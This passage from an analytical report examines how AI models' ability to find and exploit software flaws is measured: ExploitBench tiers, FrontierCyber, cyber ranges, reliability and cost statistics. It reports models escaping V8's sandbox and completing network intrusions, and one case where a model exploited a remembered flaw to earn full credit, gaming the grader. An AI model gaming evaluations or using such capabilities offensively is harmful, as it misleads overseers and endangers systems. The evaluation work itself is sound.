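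One partial remedy for memorization is to test models on flaws that became public after their training data ends. Wang and colleagues describe one such flaw in V8, reported in October 2025, which GPT-5.4 exploited with mitigations off. They also point out that most ExploitGym tasks have no complete published exploit. However, the training data may still include a flaw's description and patch, and some of the kernel flaws do have published exploits.

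Looking for new flaws in current software is a stronger remedy. Ben Asher and colleagues began with old Firefox vulnerabilities, and Opus 4.6 reproduced a surprisingly high percentage of them. They couldn't rule out that some were in the model's training data, so they switched to the current version, where a flaw that nobody had reported couldn't be in that data. But each discovery works as a test only once, because after disclosure it may be in the next model's training data.

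Contamination undermines claims that a model can discover new flaws or reason about unfamiliar ones. It matters less for attacks on unpatched machines, where a remembered exploit works as well as a new one. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that known vulnerabilities cause a large fraction of real-world harm because many devices get their patches late and the patch itself shows attackers where to look. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that these researchers, who work at Anthropic, found that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks.

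### FrontierCyber and current products

FrontierCyber is Irregular's attempt to test models on current products while keeping the results comparable. The targets include phones, routers, databases and widely used image and video software. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Each task has a fixed objective, such as reading a protected file or a phone's contacts. The model may take any route to it and proves success by retrieving a hidden flag.

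Many attempts that miss the objective are still informative, so Irregular also places markers along the way. For a browser test on a phone, for instance, it installs an app with a distinctive name. The browser shouldn't be able to tell which other apps are installed, so if that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits.

When a challenge has no known solution, its difficulty is also unknown. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand from how complex the software is, how closely experts have examined it, what access the attacker starts with, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the protections are. It then sorts the challenges into four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) and checks the estimates against how the models perform.

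Each evaluation uses a dated snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. But if someone publishes a flaw in one of the products in July, a model tested in September on a June snapshot may have an easier task than one tested in June.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), two OpenAI models attempted the same snapshot of 226 challenges.

| Difficulty estimated beforehand | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
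|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The improvement between the models is large, and both faced the same challenges. The difficulty bands are less convincing, because GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. Irregular warns that its difficulty estimate for any single challenge may be wrong, but this mismatch affects whole bands. Reporting that GPT-6 Astra solves 39% of hard real-world targets would therefore rely too heavily on the Hard label. The published assessment also doesn't state how many attempts each challenge allowed or whether OpenAI's misuse filters were on.

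Nor are the 86 solved challenges 86 zero-days. Some FrontierCyber challenges deliberately use an old version of a product with a known flaw. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found "multiple" zero-days, and it describes three of the model's findings in general terms:

- In a widely deployed database system, the model found a flaw and built an exploit that ran code with the privileges of the database server. The flaw affected the latest release at the time, and an attacker would need network access to the server.
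- In the JavaScript engine of a common browser, it also achieved code execution, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. With the sandbox on, a complete attack would need a second flaw.
- On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to change or delete them as well.

The database exploit is by far the closest to something an attacker could use directly. The browser result has the same limitation as the Firefox tests, even though it comes from a benchmark built around real systems. A reader has to check separately that the target is a current product and that its normal protections are on.

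Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's *Safety overview* makes a broader claim about hardened targets, and the two claims can both be true if the companies define "hardened" differently. A claim about hardened targets is hard to use without a list of the protections that were turned on.

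Irregular also gave the two models narrower, well-defined tasks. On those that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%, but they solved 38% and 15% of the challenges on real systems. The narrower tasks alone would have made the older model look nearly as capable as the newer one, and both look close to mastering these skills.

### The dispute over isolated code

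When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it highlighted flaws that the model had found in well-studied software. One had gone unnoticed for 17 years in FreeBSD and another for 27 years in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. Within days, people were arguing about whether much smaller models could have found the flaws too.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that small models could do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing them. He extracted the function (a self-contained block of code) that contained each flaw, added some context and asked eight models whether it was vulnerable. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model reconstructed it in full, while another,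 which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as robust.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. In a published follow-up, Fort ran six models three times on each version. They found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code, and only one model was right every time.

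False alarms matter much more in a search of a whole codebase than in a test on one function. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's test to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw". Korda and Evron counted 15,232 functions in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 150 false reports.

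*Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much isolating the flawed function had helped. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file containing a flaw or just the function, with eight runs for each. None of the 80 runs on whole files produced a complete answer. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. On the FreeBSD file, it named the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else as the flaw.

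The models did much better when given only the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run, although Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw in every run. Semgrep concludes that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", but for FreeBSD these three models needed only the function as a hint. The two companies' experiments mostly agree on that flaw, so the dispute is about whether supplying the function gives away the hard part.

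Fort answers that a well-designed system picks out the suspicious functions itself, so a model doesn't have to search everything. Some evidence supports this. In Korda and Evron's tool, conventional program analysis cut the 15,232 OpenSSL functions to 390 that outside input could reach, and a model then reduced those to 49. Semgrep also found that filtering the code with conventional tools first worked better than asking a model to read a whole file. But Korda and Evron used Claude models for the later stages, so their result shows that the search can be narrowed but doesn't show that small models can do the later stages.

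AISLE has also found real vulnerabilities. Fort counts more than 180 externally confirmed ones in over 30 projects, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits the company with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. In a later reply, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort bases his argument on such public credits. They are good evidence that finding serious flaws doesn't require Mythos Preview, but weaker evidence about small models, because AISLE's system combines expert design with a range of models, some of them Anthropic's.

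Neither experiment shows whether small models have matched Mythos Preview, because Fort didn't run a search and Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same codebase, scaffold and budget, and count false alarms as well as discoveries.

The dispute is also mainly about finding flaws. Fort asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible plans, but the models had no tools and nobody tried the plans. He accepts that building exploits may depend more on the strongest models, but argues that defenders need to build exploits less often than they need to find and patch flaws.

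Anthropic's own tests support the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. In one test, models had to do both in fully patched open-source software, with no hints about where to look. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 made progress in 79.4%, 80.0% and 78.7% of tries. The top grade required taking control of what the program does next, and they reached it 4, 13 and 17 times respectively. A small model that equalled Mythos at finding flaws could therefore be far behind it at exploiting them.

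## Measuring how far an exploit gets, how often and at what cost

A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to a model that never reached the faulty code and a model that stopped one step short of code execution. The difference matters because the second model's successor may need only a small improvement to finish the exploit. A single success also doesn't show whether the model can repeat it every time or once in fifty tries, or whether repeating it costs ten dollars or ten thousand.

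### Where attempts stop

ExploitBench, from Lee and Brumley, uses 41 known flaws in V8, with V8's default protections on. Its 16 checks fall into five tiers:

1. reaching the faulty code (two checks)
2. triggering the flaw, so that the vulnerable version misbehaves and the patched version doesn't (three)
3. gaining limited control inside V8's own sandbox (four)
4. gaining access to the program's memory outside that sandbox (five)
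5. taking over what the program does next, up to code execution (two)

V8's sandbox is a barrier around the memory that holds a web page's objects. It is separate from Chrome's outer sandbox, which ExploitBench leaves out.

Each model had three runs per flaw and up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool use. A flaw counts towards a tier if at least one of the three runs passed a check in that tier. The table gives the May 2026 results for six of the nine models. The public models ran through their developers' ordinary services, and Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley access to the unreleased Mythos Preview.

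| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside V8's sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Achieved code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

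Five of these models would score zero on a pass-or-fail test, but the middle columns show how they differ. Opus 4.7 gained some control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws, while Haiku 4.5 rarely even triggered one. The first column is a weak measure of skill because the models received the patch, which shows where the faulty lines are.

Dividing each count by the one before it shows where the flaws drop out.

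| Step | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| From reaching the code to triggering the flaw | 37 of 41 (90%) | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| From triggering to control inside the sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| From inside the sandbox to beyond it | 21 of 35 (60%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| From beyond the sandbox to code execution | 18 of 21 (86%) | – |

These shares are approximate, since a model can sometimes pass a check in one tier without passing any in the tier before.

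Both models failed most often at V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview reached it on 35 flaws and failed to get past it on 14. The loss is larger when counted by run, since 99 of the model's 123 runs gained control inside the sandbox but only 41 got beyond it. Lee and Brumley nevertheless write that Mythos Preview met no boundary there and put its rate of getting past the sandbox at close to 100%. Their figure covers only the 21 flaws on which the model did get past it, so a high rate was inevitable.

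How far the public models got also depended on the type of flaw. They got furthest on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, and made little progress on flaws in V8's compiler. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both kinds. A benchmark with more compiler flaws would therefore have lowered the public models' results more than it changed Mythos Preview's.

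Lee and Brumley argue that the public models were limited by reasoning ability, not by the number of turns. Their evidence is fairly good: failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn maximum. They also argue that each tier takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their averages don't support this. In the runs that reached each tier, Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to get beyond it. With averages that close to 300, a longer limit might have helped some runs through the last two tiers.

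Accounts also differ on how independent the Mythos Preview results are. Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself, then gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Automatic grading limits how much this matters, but whoever runs a model can still affect its score.

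### Losses within a stage

Two runs can stop at the same stage for different reasons. *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied these reasons by testing GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Qwen-3.6-plus on 55 CTF exercises and ten flaws from real software. All four models used the same minimal scaffold, and a run got credit for progress only if the target's behaviour confirmed it.

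Of 157 runs, 114 (73%) got no further than sending input to the target, without confirming that it had the intended effect. Another 32 produced output that might have helped the attack, but the models hadn't verified it. Only one run captured the flag. The 114 may include runs in which the input worked but the model failed to check, so the count doesn't separate failed attacks from poor checking.

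Models also had trouble learning from failure. Zhang and colleagues compared each of 447 revisions with the version before it. Only 34 (7.6%) made confirmed progress, while 380 got as far as before and 32 got less far. In a small experiment with nine trials per condition, models found where a failure began in eight trials when given a structured error report and in four when given ordinary feedback. Even with the report, they produced a precise repair in only three.

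A similar loss occurred between planning and writing code. Sonnet 5's plans passed Zhang and colleagues' checks on 17 of 55 exercises, but none of its implementations passed. A correct plan is therefore weak evidence of a working exploit, which matters when a test judges models by their explanations of an attack, as Fort's test of small models on the FreeBSD flaw did.

None of the ten tasks on real software ended with the flaw fully reproduced. In four, the program rejected the input as malformed, and in another four it crashed for an unrelated reason. In one, the input acted on the wrong part of the program. In the last, the input made the vulnerable and patched versions behave differently but caused the wrong crash.

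These results are better evidence of how attempts fail than of how often a well-equipped attacker would fail. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws in ExploitGym with its developer's scaffold, so POMA's minimal scaffold probably explains part of the model's poor results there. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their samples are too small to estimate general failure rates, and they didn't test the models strongest at exploitation.

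### From 18 flaws to a perfect score

Scores on ExploitBench reached the maximum within four months. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% for that model, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI tested its own models without production safeguards. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 78.0%.

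GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 78.5% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of flaws the model exploited. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model makes five attempts on each flaw and gets credit for every check that any attempt passed, or full credit if any attempt achieved code execution. OpenAI averages these scores over the 41 flaws. A model that passed every check in the first four tiers would score 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, without ever achieving code execution.

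A score of 100% is less ambiguous, because it requires code execution on every task in at least one of five attempts, though it doesn't require every attempt to succeed. Epoch AI plots the public leaderboard's average share of checks passed per run. That number is lower for any model whose runs vary, so OpenAI's scores and the leaderboard's aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI also warns that memory of old flaws may have inflated the result. On one task, GPT-6 Astra received the description and patch for a V8 flaw and failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different known flaw from the same period, exploited that one and got full credit.

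This case exposes a gap in ExploitBench's grading. Its random challenges test what an exploit can do, regardless of which flaw made it possible, so a model can earn full credit by remembering a more useful flaw. Full credit earned this way still shows real ability, but not the ability to exploit the 41 chosen flaws. Lee and Brumley argue that the challenges make it useless to copy an exploit from a published account, and the challenges did block 429 submissions that contained fixed values.

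To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a second test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit, which it couldn't have done from memory alone.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much the model had memorized. The new score can't be a simple count of flaws solved, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8. It may be an average over repeated runs, which is harsher than taking the best of five. The new test also includes official Chrome releases, and OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions.

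Comparing two models on the same test avoids most of these problems. GPT-6 Astra scored seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws but only 1.3 times as high on the old ones, which had become too easy to show most of the difference. Part of the gap on the new flaws came from the 300-turn limit, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits, but GPT-6 Astra's score was still more than three times that figure.

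### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A best-of-several score answers whether a model ever succeeds. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs don't affect one another. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in one run out of three has a 70% chance of at least one success in three runs, because 1 − (2/3)^3 is about 0.70. In five runs the chance is 87%, and in ten it is 98%. The model is equally capable in all three cases, so a score means little without the number of tries.

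Lee and Brumley's results show the same effect. Mythos Preview achieved code execution in at least one of three runs on 18 of 41 flaws, or 44%. Among those 18, the median was two successful runs out of three. That median implies between 28 and 44 successes in all 123 runs, so between 23% and 36% of individual runs succeeded.

The formula can't reliably predict the score for many tries from the score for one, because some tasks are much harder than others. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI used alongside ExploitBench, tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first try. If every task had been equally hard, four tries would have raised the score to 96%. The actual score was 68.7%, because the model failed many tasks on all four tries.

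Testers should publish the results for each task as well as the average. A 50% average could come from a model that always solves half the tasks, or from one that has an even chance of solving each one. After a failed attempt, an attacker would do better to choose another target in the first case but to try again in the second.

For its ten multi-stage attack scenarios, Irregular reports both how many a model solved at least once and the model's average success rate. GPT-6 Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once, with an average of 27%, according to OpenAI's system card. The number solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can practise in private, while the average is closer to what an attacker with a single chance should expect.

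Small samples add another source of error. Suppose an exploit works in all 12 of 12 runs. If its true success rate were 78%, a streak that long would still happen about 5% of the time. The 12 successes therefore support a rate above about 78%, using a one-sided 95% bound, but they don't establish 90% or 99%. The bound for n successes in n runs is 0.05^(1/n), which gives:

| Unbroken successes | Supported success rate |
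|---|---|
| 3 | Above about 37% |
| 12 | Above about 78% |
| 29 | Above about 90% |
| 59 | Above about 95% |

By the same arithmetic, a model that fails all three of its runs on a flaw could still have a true success rate as high as 63% on that flaw. Opus 4.7 never achieved code execution in 123 runs, which is much stronger evidence of a low success rate. If the runs were independent, its average success rate across these flaws was probably below about 2.4%, at least with this scaffold and budget.

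### How reliable a finished exploit has to be

A model may need many runs to write an exploit that then works almost every time. The attacker can save that exploit and use it without the model, so the model's success rate per run mainly determines what the exploit costs to produce. Whether the attacker can plan an operation around it depends on how reliably the exploit itself works.

ExploitBench tests an exploit's reliability only lightly. An exploit that works half the time would pass all three rounds about one time in eight. But a model may submit as often as it likes and keeps any credit it earns, so submitting that exploit ten times would give it a 74% chance of passing at least once.

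Security contests set explicit standards. v8CTF, Google's reward programme for V8 exploits, required a success rate of at least 80% and a running time under five minutes when it opened in October 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*. The Linux 6.1 rules for kernelCTF, Google's similar programme for the Linux kernel, set no minimum success rate for the basic reward on the standard target but added a $10,000 bonus for exploits that worked in 90% of runs. On a target with experimental protections, which introduce some randomness, an exploit had to work at least 70% of the time to qualify.

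Pwn2Own, a long-running contest in which researchers attack fully updated products in front of judges, has traditionally allowed up to three attempts within a time limit. An exploit that works one time in three would have a 70% chance of winning under that rule but fall below all of Google's thresholds. A win shows that someone can break into a current product, which is harder than exploiting the outdated software in many benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence that the exploit is reliable.

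Passing a threshold is also weaker evidence of reliability when the organisers check it with only a few runs. Nine successes in ten runs meet a 90% standard, but by the same 95% bound they support only the claim that the true rate is above about 61%. The kernelCTF rules also let Google rerun the check a reasonable number of times, which makes the standard somewhat more lenient.

Cheng and colleagues say that stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell, because an attacker may get only one attempt. They describe a V8 flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview produced an exploit for it that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. This is one case, but it shows that models can improve an exploit's reliability as well as produce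 a first working version.

Making an exploit reliable can take people a long time. In *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security company Calif describes a browser attack on Windows that it completed in early May 2026. The attack worked, but not often enough, so the team tuned it on and off for a couple more weeks until it succeeded nearly every time. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded the same success before and after the tuning.

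Even an exploit that never fails in the laboratory may fail elsewhere. ExploitBench runs each exploit against one fixed build of V8, but an attacker may not know which version the target has or what else the program has been doing. Lee and Brumley exclude from their test both this kind of reliability and the work of turning an exploit into something an attacker could deploy, and they warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

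### Scaffolds, coaching and budgets

The same model can get quite different scores depending on the software around it. To measure this, Lee and Brumley tested models in up to three arrangements. In the main one, every model used the same plain scaffold without help during the run. In the second, called coached here, the scaffold sent automatic reminders if a model went 50 turns without submitting anything, had used 75% of its turns or tried to stop early. The third, used only for GPT-5.5, was Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold.

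| GPT-5.5's arrangement | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside V8's sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Achieved code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Plain scaffold with coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Coaching and Codex each helped GPT-5.5 gain control inside the sandbox on many more flaws, but neither helped it get beyond the sandbox more often. Codex's largest effect was to cut costs by about 80%. Lee and Brumley attribute this partly to Codex managing the model's context better and partly to the model stopping early when it judged that it had finished.

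Other models responded differently to the reminders. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws without coaching and 8 with it. But its coached runs also had about three times as many connection failures with Google's service. Those failures ended runs early, so the drop is not clear evidence that coaching made the model worse at the task.

With coaching, Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21 without it, but achieved code execution on 16, down from 18. Each flaw had only three runs, so a difference of two flaws is too small to show that coaching did harm. Cheng and colleagues report that the model achieved code execution on 21 different flaws across the two arrangements, so it succeeded on 13 in both, five only without coaching and three only with it. A tester who used only one arrangement would have missed at least three flaws that the model could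 exploit.

Scaffolds matter on other benchmarks too. Zhang and colleagues cite CyberGym scores for GLM-5.1 of 68.7% in Claude Code and 84.0% in Xuanwu Atuin AI, a specialised security system. That difference is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models. Developers comparing models should therefore hold the scaffold constant. To estimate what an attacker could do, a government needs results from the best scaffold available to attackers.

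Testers must also choose whether to limit turns, time or money. Lee and Brumley limit turns because prices and response speeds depend on the company that runs the model. They note that in ExploitGym, the number of turns that models completed in the same two hours varied about eightfold. Turns are a fairer unit for comparing reasoning, but attackers have limited time and money, so a threat assessment also needs to include how much of each was used.

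A turn limit can also distort results. It counts a short thought and a long one equally, and it can stop a capable model that works in many small steps. The limit halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's newer flaws. When a model's score is still rising at the limit, it partly reflects the limit itself and is better treated as a minimum.

### The cost of a solved flaw

The average price of a run understates the cost of a success because it leaves out the money spent on failed runs. Mythos Preview's runs cost $203.93 on average in the main arrangement, so its 123 runs, three on each of 41 flaws, cost about $25,100 in total. It solved 18 flaws, at roughly $1,400 per solved flaw. The cost per successful run is lower, between about $570 and $900, because the model solved many of the flaws more than once.

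Neither average holds for every flaw. On the flaw that GPT-5.5 also exploited, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three runs, at a median cost of $43. An attacker who could recognise the easy flaws in advance would pay much less than $1,400. Someone who needed to exploit a particular hard flaw might spend far more without getting a working exploit.

Cost per success can also make a weak model look competitive. GPT-5.5's 123 runs in Codex cost about $10 each, or $1,230 in total, and solved one flaw. Its cost per solved flaw is slightly lower than that of Mythos Preview, which solved 18. Opus 4.7's runs cost about $3,600 without achieving code execution, so it has no cost per success. The cost needs to appear next to the number of flaws solved.

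These figures cover only the cost of using the model, not the work of the people who built the test environment, chose the flaws and confirmed the results. They also depend on how usage is billed. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the model's developer, which let them reuse stored context at a discount, halved the cost of each set of runs without changing the scores. The cost of the same ability also falls with newer models. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

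An attacker would compare an exploit's cost with its expected gain. Cheng and colleagues measured the gain directly for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They had models try to repeat, in simulation, 12 attacks reported after January 1, 2026. Across its best of eight tries on each contract, Mythos Preview took a total of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The gap arose largely because only Mythos Preview exploited every contract, so it depends on how much money a few contracts held.

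Reward programmes give a rough price for human exploit work. Google's *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023) says the company's 2020 programme was its first to pay for exploits of known flaws that the researcher hadn't discovered. v8CTF uses the same approach, and its $10,000 reward is about seven times Mythos Preview's $1,400 per flaw.

The comparison favours the model in several ways. A v8CTF entry has to work on the version of V8 that Google is running at the time and meet the reliability rule, whereas ExploitBench supplies a fixed vulnerable version and accepts three successful rounds. The reward also doesn't measure labour costs, since Google pays only the first person to exploit a given flaw, and others may do the same work and receive nothing. The kernelCTF rules suggest how much the reliability requirement may be worth. Google offered $21,337 for a working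 exploit on its standard target and another $10,000, about 47% more, if it worked 90% of the time.

Development time is another possible comparison. Calif estimates that top offensive security firms used to need six months to a year of nearly full-time work to turn newly discovered browser flaws into a reliable exploit. In 2026, its own team of three people working part-time finished the exploits for one part of the browser within two weeks of finding the flaws. The person who found all the bugs had almost no experience of browser research.

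In OpenAI's own browser test, GPT-6 Astra worked without human ideas or direction, running up to 64 copies in parallel. It found new flaws and built a complete exploit in 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's normal protections. The model took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. The 41-hour total is far below Calif's estimate for expert firms, even allowing for the parallel copies. However, Calif's estimate includes making the exploit reliable, and OpenAI published neither a success rate for the finished exploit nor the cost of the computing.

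## From a single exploit to a whole intrusion, with and without defenders

Cyber ranges test whether a model can get from a first foothold to a goal elsewhere in a simulated network. The model is given the foothold and the goal, and has to find the route itself.

Single-exploit tests such as ExploitGym remove much of the difficulty by pointing the model to a flaw. On a range, the model first has to work out which machines are worth attacking. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a password it overlooked in the first hour may be what it needs in the tenth. Many promising routes are dead ends, and a model that persists with one can use up its whole budget on it. The model also has to notice its errors, such as a misidentified machine, and recover from them without help.

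Long attacks are also difficult to keep track of. A run can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold for The Last Ones summarizes earlier material as the run goes on, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. If the summary drops a detail, the model has to find it again.

### How small failures add up

Suppose an attack has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps don't affect one another, and a single failure ends the attack. The chance of completing it is:

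p^n

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 7 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 3% |
| 95% | 70% | 19% |
| 99% | 93% | 72% |

In a test of single steps, models that score 95% and 99% look almost equally good. On a 32-step attack, the first would finish about a fifth of the time and the second almost three-quarters of the time. Steady improvement in individual skills can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

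Irregular's September 2026 results show a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on isolated network-attack tasks and 27% on multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and 59%. The scenarios aren't just chains of those tasks, so the formula can't explain the whole drop, but anyone who saw only the isolated-task scores would have expected much better results on the scenarios.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a failed step rarely ends an attack on a range. The model can try again. If it has r independent tries at each step, the chance of completing the attack becomes:

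(1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

A model with a 50% chance of success at each step would complete 32 steps in a row about once in four billion attempts. With ten tries per step, it would complete all 32 about 97% of the time. Alternative routes also help, since two independent routes that each work 19% of the time give a 34% chance that at least one works.

The formula is also too optimistic in one respect, because it treats all steps as equally hard. A real attack may contain one step that the model can't do at all, even with retries. A model could pass 31 of 32 steps every time and never reach the goal. Testers therefore have to count completed attacks directly rather than calculate them from an average step score.

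### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built two ranges that it has used to compare several generations of models. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a corporate network. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with network access.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest.

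The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that Folkerts and colleagues estimate a human expert would need for the whole attack. By that estimate, the expert would average about 16 minutes on each step the model completed and 48 minutes on each remaining step, so the step count made the run look closer to success than it was. The human times are rough, since AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack.

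Larger token budgets helped every generation of model. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. The relationship was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and Folkerts and colleagues found no point at which the gains stopped. They note that the operator needs no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

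Progress on Cooling Tower was slower. The most recent models in that study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

In April 2026, a model completed The Last Ones for the first time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model. Both models had up to 100 million tokens. Since the three successful attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, which means many of them stopped well short of the goal.

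The same version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI warns against reading this as a weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck earlier in the chain, in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

Later that spring, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

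Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between 6 and 3 on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved. Since both versions had the same name, anyone reporting a range result needs to identify the version as well as the model. Neither of AISI's spring posts states whether the developers' misuse filters were on.

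AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access. The ranges had no defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. It could therefore retry as often as its budget allowed, which makes long attack chains much easier.

### The trend in task length

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. For this it uses self-contained exercises instead of ranges. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

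To estimate the rate of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows over t months by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or almost six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI is unsure whether they belong to a new, faster trend or are a one-time departure from the old one.

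The direction of the trend is well supported. Leaving any one model out of the February calculation keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures how well models perform long tasks, imply a similar doubling time for software engineering, 4.2 months.

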